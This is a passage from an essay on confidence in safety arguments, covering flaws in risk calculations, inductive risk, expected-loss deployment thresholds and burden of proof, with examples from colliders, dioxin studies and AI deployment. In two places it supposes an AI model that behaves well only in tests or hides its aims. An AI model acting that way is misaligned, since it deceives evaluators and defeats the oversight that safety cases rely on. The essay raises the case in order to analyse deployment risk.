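Few engineers seem to use such calculations. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems. All 19 relied on review by other people, 12 had searched for defeaters and 9 had used checklists. Only 2 had used a quantitative method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods. One thought that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". The researchers recruited the interviewees through their professional contacts, so the proportions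 may not hold for engineers in general. The interviewees' reliance on review also doesn't show that it works well, and one of them thought that people already rely on it too much.

There are historical examples both for and against stating confidence as a number. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on calculations that understated the risk. But officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. A number would at least have exposed this disagreement, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

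Diemert and Weber propose a compromise in which engineers express confidence in words such as "high" or "very low" and combine them by explicit rules. This avoids false precision, but the doubts still accumulate. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a claim that depends on 15 to 25 others, each with "high" confidence, may deserve only "medium". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes having a panel of language models estimate the probabilities. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the models' reasoning, but repeating it would reproduce any mistake the models share.

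Rough numbers can still help people decide what to improve first. In the cyberattack example, raising confidence in monitoring from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the product by half, while raising confidence in updates to the safety case from 0.9 to 1 would increase it by only a ninth. Even if the initial figures are somewhat wrong, monitoring is still likely to be the best place to start.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

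Doubts about an argument matter most when its conclusion is that something terrible is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the point roughly as follows:

1. A report calculates that a catastrophe has a probability of p.
2. The calculation gives the probability of the catastrophe on the assumption that the report's argument is sound.
3. There is some probability f that the argument is flawed.
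4. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has some other probability r.
5. So the overall probability is p(1 − f) + rf.

Suppose a developer calculates that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind this figure is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, to the overall risk. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under 1 in a million. The overall risk is therefore about 100 times the calculated one. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so reducing the calculated risk to one in a billion would make almost no difference to the total.

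For ordinary risks the correction is small. If the hospital estimates a mistake rate of 3%, and there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed and the rate is really 20%, the overall estimate rises only to about 3.2%.

#### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues look to other fields for evidence about f. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and papers can have serious flaws without being retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of drug administrations, even though lives may depend on it. These figures don't transfer directly to safety cases, but they make an f as low as one in a million hard to believe.

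Their main example is particle physics. Before physicists switched on a collider at Brookhaven in the United States, they investigated whether it could produce "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

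The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. But even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone looking at the evidence would be on a planet that had survived. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed this problem after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion was probably right despite the gap.

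Ord and colleagues separate errors of calculation from errors in the model and in the underlying theory. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. Its designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Checking their arithmetic would not have revealed the omission. The equivalent for a learned system would be a correct calculation from 10,000 tests that omit the situations in which the system fails.

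*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to court cases about dangerous experiments. It quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano speaking of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge can't check the physics behind such a number, but can ask how anyone could be anywhere near that sure of not having made a mistake.

#### How dangerous a flaw would be

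Ord and colleagues accept that when a report states a moderate risk, a flaw in it could just as well mean that the real risk is lower. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, they argue, almost any other value would be higher. They acknowledge that their own argument could also be flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take such reports at face value. A reader who would otherwise have raised their estimate of a risk from one in a billion to one in a million should still raise it to about one in 10 million.

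Their formula depends heavily on r, and they admit there is usually little evidence for its value. A flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger. If someone gives a bad proof that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, we have no more reason to worry about dropping pencils. Someone with good independent grounds for thinking a catastrophe unlikely can set r very low, and if r is one in a million, the correction becomes tiny. The formula therefore can't show that a risk is high, but it does show that anyone who states a tiny risk and can't rule out errors in the argument also needs reasons to believe that the harm is unlikely if the argument fails.

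For a learned system, r also depends on what the flaw is. Suppose the 1% chance of a flaw consists of a 0.9% chance of an ordinary error, such as a spreadsheet mistake, and a 0.1% chance that the model behaves well only in tests. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 in the first case and 1 in 10 in the second. Ordinary errors then add less than one in a million to the total risk, while the second flaw adds 1 in 10,000, although it is only a ninth as likely. In this example, a developer who puts most effort into the most likely flaws would be concentrating on those that add the least risk.

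Ord and colleagues recommend a second, independent argument. If two arguments each support a stated risk of one in a million and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. With r still at 1%, the overall risk falls from about 100 in a million to about 2 in a million. If a shared assumption raises the chance that both are flawed to 1 in 1,000, the risk falls only to about 11 in a million. A safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, which Mangano co-wrote, combines arguments in this way. It argues that black holes created in the collider would evaporate at once, and that any that didn't would keep an electric charge. It also argues that stable, neutral black holes would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed some stars that astronomers can still see.

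A developer can also lower r directly by limiting what a system could do if its safety argument were wrong. If cutting a model off from the internet and capping its spending reduced r from 1% to 0.01%, the overall risk would fall from about 100 in a million to about 2 in a million, even if the argument about the model's behaviour were no more reliable.

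## How much confidence is enough

Suppose the assessors of the ventilator system are 93% confident that it stays within its limit, and raising that figure would take another year of work. The hospital has to decide whether 93% is enough. That depends on how bad it would be to rely on the claim if it is false, so the hospital can't decide from the test results alone.

Philosophers use the term *inductive risk*, which Carl Hempel introduced in 1965, for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

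### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists can't handle inductive risk without making ethical judgements:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
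4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. So scientists make ethical judgements as part of their job.

For example, people should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists needed that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

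Wavell objects that the argument covers only applied science, since it doesn't show that ethics affects which hypotheses scientists accept purely to advance knowledge. Even if that is right, the argument would still apply to safety claims, because people make them to decide whether to use something.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejects premise 1. Suppose tests on a sample make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might justify a vet in vaccinating a pet monkey but not a doctor in vaccinating a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will therefore serve one of them badly. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report the probability and let each of them decide.

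Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that the objection was weighty. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument has faults but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

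Jeffrey's division of labour suits safety cases in one respect, because the same evidence often informs several decisions. A confidence of 93% might be enough to let the ventilator system prompt a doctor to recheck a patient, but not to let it act alone. However, the division works only if the assessors can justify the probability they report and can reach it without making value judgements.

### Value judgements inside the evidence

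Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists take inductive risks long before anyone has a probability to report, when they choose methods, describe data and interpret results. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists evaluated the same liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. In the last evaluation, which the paper industry had requested, seven pathologists couldn't agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin as a result.

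A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who classes them all as cancer. The two pathologists differ over which mistake to risk when a slide is unclear, and a regulator who sees only the final count can't undo their choices.

This is a problem for Kaas and Habli, who hold that value judgements end once people have set the safety requirements and the threshold for "safe enough". They concede in a footnote that values also influence which evidence people gather and how they interpret it, but think the factual and evaluative questions remain separate in principle.

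Suppose that a test of the ventilator system includes 500 recommended tube removals. In 15 of them the patient clearly still needed the tube, and another 12 were borderline, such as when a patient needed it again four days later because of a new infection. If only the clear cases count as mistakes, the error rate is 3.0%, which is within the system's 5% limit. If the borderline cases count too, the rate is 5.4%, which exceeds the same limit.

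The choice of grader matters in a similar way. Douglas notes that it can help to hide from pathologists which rats received dioxin, because their leniency or strictness then affects treated and untreated rats alike, and the difference between the groups stays about the same. (Blinding couldn't fully work for these slides, because the higher doses caused visible liver damage.) But a safety claim usually concerns the rate of harm itself, not a difference between groups. If a program that grades a chatbot's answers is too lenient, the measured rate of harm will be too low no matter how many answers it grades.

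Choosing the test set also means choosing which mistakes to risk. The dioxin study used 50 rats at each dose, too few to detect a dose that gave cancer to an extra 1% of them. Some scientists still took the lack of a visible effect at the lowest dose as a sign that low doses were safe. Countries that assumed a safe dose set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than countries that did not. A hospital also accepts a risk on behalf of patients with a rare disease, perhaps without noticing, when it leaves them out of its test because they are hard to recruit.

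*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail rates and ignore severity. On such a benchmark, a rude answer and a usable recipe for a poison could each count as one failure. The threshold for passing may also be little more than a convention. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, discuss a common hiring rule that counts an outcome as unfair if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. The 80% figure comes from legal precedent and tradition, and they know of no evidence that it marks unfairness better than 70% or 90% would.

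Kaas and Habli are right that a fully specified safety claim is true or false whatever anyone values, but setting a threshold doesn't fully specify the claim or settle how much confidence in it is enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recommend a procedure from psychological testing that could keep such choices visible. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw from a score, list the conditions under which it would follow, look for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A hospital that did this could report both 3.0% and 5.4%, and say which patients the test left out. It could also define "mistake" before the test, though some ambiguities, like those in the liver slides, appear only when people look at the data.

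### The expected-loss threshold

Suppose a company must either deploy a system now or never deploy it. Deploying it brings a benefit B if the system is safe and causes a loss L if it is unsafe. Not deploying it brings neither. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe.

1. The expected value of deploying is (1 − p)B − pL.
2. The expected value of not deploying is 0.
3. So deploying is better only if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means that p is less than B/(B + L).

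Jeffrey applies the same reasoning to someone who wants to skate on a frozen lake and thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, so p, the probability that it breaks, is 20%. If falling in would be as bad as skating would be good, the threshold is 50% and the skater should go. If falling in would be ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9% and the skater should stay off.

| Loss compared with benefit | Threshold for the probability of being unsafe | Confidence needed |
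|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 19 times | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000 times | About 0.1% | About 99.9% |
| 1 million times | About 0.0001% | About 99.9999% |

People who treat 95% confidence as enough for every claim are in effect assuming that the loss from a mistake is always 19 times the benefit of success. If the loss were 1,000 times the benefit, they would need about 99.9% confidence. Few arguments about a language model's behaviour could justify that much, because doubts about their parts add up quickly. Reducing the loss may be easier. If restricting what the model can access cut the loss from 1,000 times the benefit to 50 times, about 98% confidence would be enough.

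L is the average loss if the system is unsafe, which can be much smaller than the worst loss. If an unsafe system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 100,000 times B, and otherwise does little harm, L is about 1,000 times B.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose L is 1,000 times B, and the developer receives the whole benefit but would bear only 1% of the loss. The developer's own loss would then be 10 times its benefit, so its self-interest favors deploying whenever p is below about 9%. The threshold is 0.1% when everyone's losses are counted, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone.

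### When no single probability is justified

The rule needs a value for p, but an assessor may be able to justify only a range. Wilson and colleagues suggest stating such a range openly, for example by saying that a model has between a 25% and a 50% chance of producing inaccurate information. The rule then gives a clear decision only if the whole range is on one side of the threshold.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, discusses methods economists have developed for this situation. They call a quantity *partially identified* if the data and assumptions narrow it to a range, but no amount of further data of the same kind would narrow it to a single value. The second hospital's mistake rate was an example, because more tests on other patients could not reveal how the system does on patients with the untested disease. Researchers can narrow the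 range by assuming more, but Manski warns that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. He also criticises Rudner for assuming that a scientist has to accept or reject a hypothesis, since a decision-maker can take all the remaining possibilities into account.

Two rules for doing so are *maximin* and *minimax regret*. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible result is best. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances, and minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

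Suppose L is 1,000 times B, and the company can justify only the claim that p is between 0.01% and 0.15%. The table gives expected values as multiples of B.

| Choice | If p is 0.01% | If p is 0.15% | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Deploy to everyone | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deploy to 64% of users | 0.58 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.32 |

Under maximin the company should not deploy, because any deployment could have a negative expected value. Under minimax regret it should deploy if the choice is all or nothing, because the regret would be 0.9 from wrongly holding back and only 0.5 from wrongly deploying. If the company can split its users, under minimax regret it should deploy to 64% of them, which limits the regret from either mistake.

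If p could be as high as 1%, the largest regret from full deployment would rise to about 9, and minimax regret would favour deploying to only about 9% of users. If the company knew nothing about p, the share would be B/(B + L), or about 0.1%. These shares make sense only if deploying to fewer users reduces the loss. Limiting deployment offers little protection against a model that could cause a catastrophe with only one user, or before its release.

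Jeffrey criticised a version of maximin as extreme pessimism, because it amounts to assuming that nature is a malicious opponent. That criticism is fair when the uncertainty is about ice or vaccines, but weaker when the danger comes from attackers who will look for a model's worst behaviour, or from a model that may be hiding its aims. Manski acknowledges that both rules cover only the possibilities that someone has listed.

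### The burden of proof

Navaie proposes that a safety claim should require more evidence the more severe and irreversible the harm would be if the claim were wrong. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is an analogy for this, but the number itself shouldn't be applied to AI because AI has no comparable record of past failures. People should examine every safety claim as though it were false, and those who make the claim bear the burden of proof.

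Navaie would ask researchers with exploratory ideas mainly to label their conjectures and list what they are unsure of. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk would need an independent replication or an outside attempt to break it. Claims used to justify deployment would have to meet all eight of Navaie's principles, which also cover openness about data and funding.

The expected-loss rule makes part of this proposal precise. When the loss is large, making it ten times larger cuts the acceptable doubt to about a tenth. But the rule also includes the benefit, which Navaie's principle leaves out. Under that principle alone, a medicine that saves thousands of lives would need as much evidence as a cosmetic with the same possible side effects.

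Navaie supports the call for independent checks with the pilot survey, in which none of ten alignment papers cited such a check. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, so the researchers were not simply careless about uncertainty. But a survey of ten papers by one coder is weak evidence about the field, and a study of at least 30 papers with two coders is still under way. The survey also counted only checks that the papers themselves cited, so it would miss any that others carried out later. It didn't cover decisions to deploy models, some of which outside evaluators do review.

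Navaie acknowledges that a laboratory that adopts these standards on its own will take on burdens that its competitors avoid, and proposes that conferences, funders and regulators require the standards of everyone. Funders could, for instance, set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

#### The cost of waiting

A demanding standard can do harm. Suppose doctors remove the breathing tube too early in 8% of removals without the ventilator system and 6% with it. The 6% rate exceeds the hospital's 5% limit, but rejecting the system would mean 20 more early removals in every 1,000. Manski makes a related criticism of medical trials. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, but a 10 to 20% chance of rejecting one that is better. The theory of hypothesis testing doesn't justify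 this asymmetry, and the convention doesn't account for how much patients lose from each kind of mistake.

It therefore seems fairer to compare a system with the existing alternative than to hold it to a fixed limit, at least where people already do the same job and have a track record, as with driving. The expected-loss rule allows for this if B and L measure the difference from what would happen otherwise. The comparison has to cover the same kinds of cases, though, and include harms that the alternative doesn't cause. For example, a software fault can affect every hospital that uses the software on the same day, while a doctor's misjudgement affects one patient at a time.

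When a new model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the existing alternative is usually an older model that couldn't, so comparing the two gives no reason to require less confidence that the new model is safe. Developers sometimes argue that a competitor will release a similar model anyway. But this reduces the loss attributable to their own release only if the competitor's model would cause the same harm, and every developer can make the same argument about the others.

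Waiting can also be better even when the expected-loss rule would allow deployment, because most companies can deploy later instead. Suppose L is 1,000 times B and p is 0.05%, half the maximum the rule allows. Deploying now has an expected value of about half of B. If a few more months of testing would certainly reveal whether the model is unsafe, testing first is better as long as the delay loses less than about half of B. If the extra tests would catch only one unsafe model in ten, testing first is better only if the delay loses less than about 5% of B.
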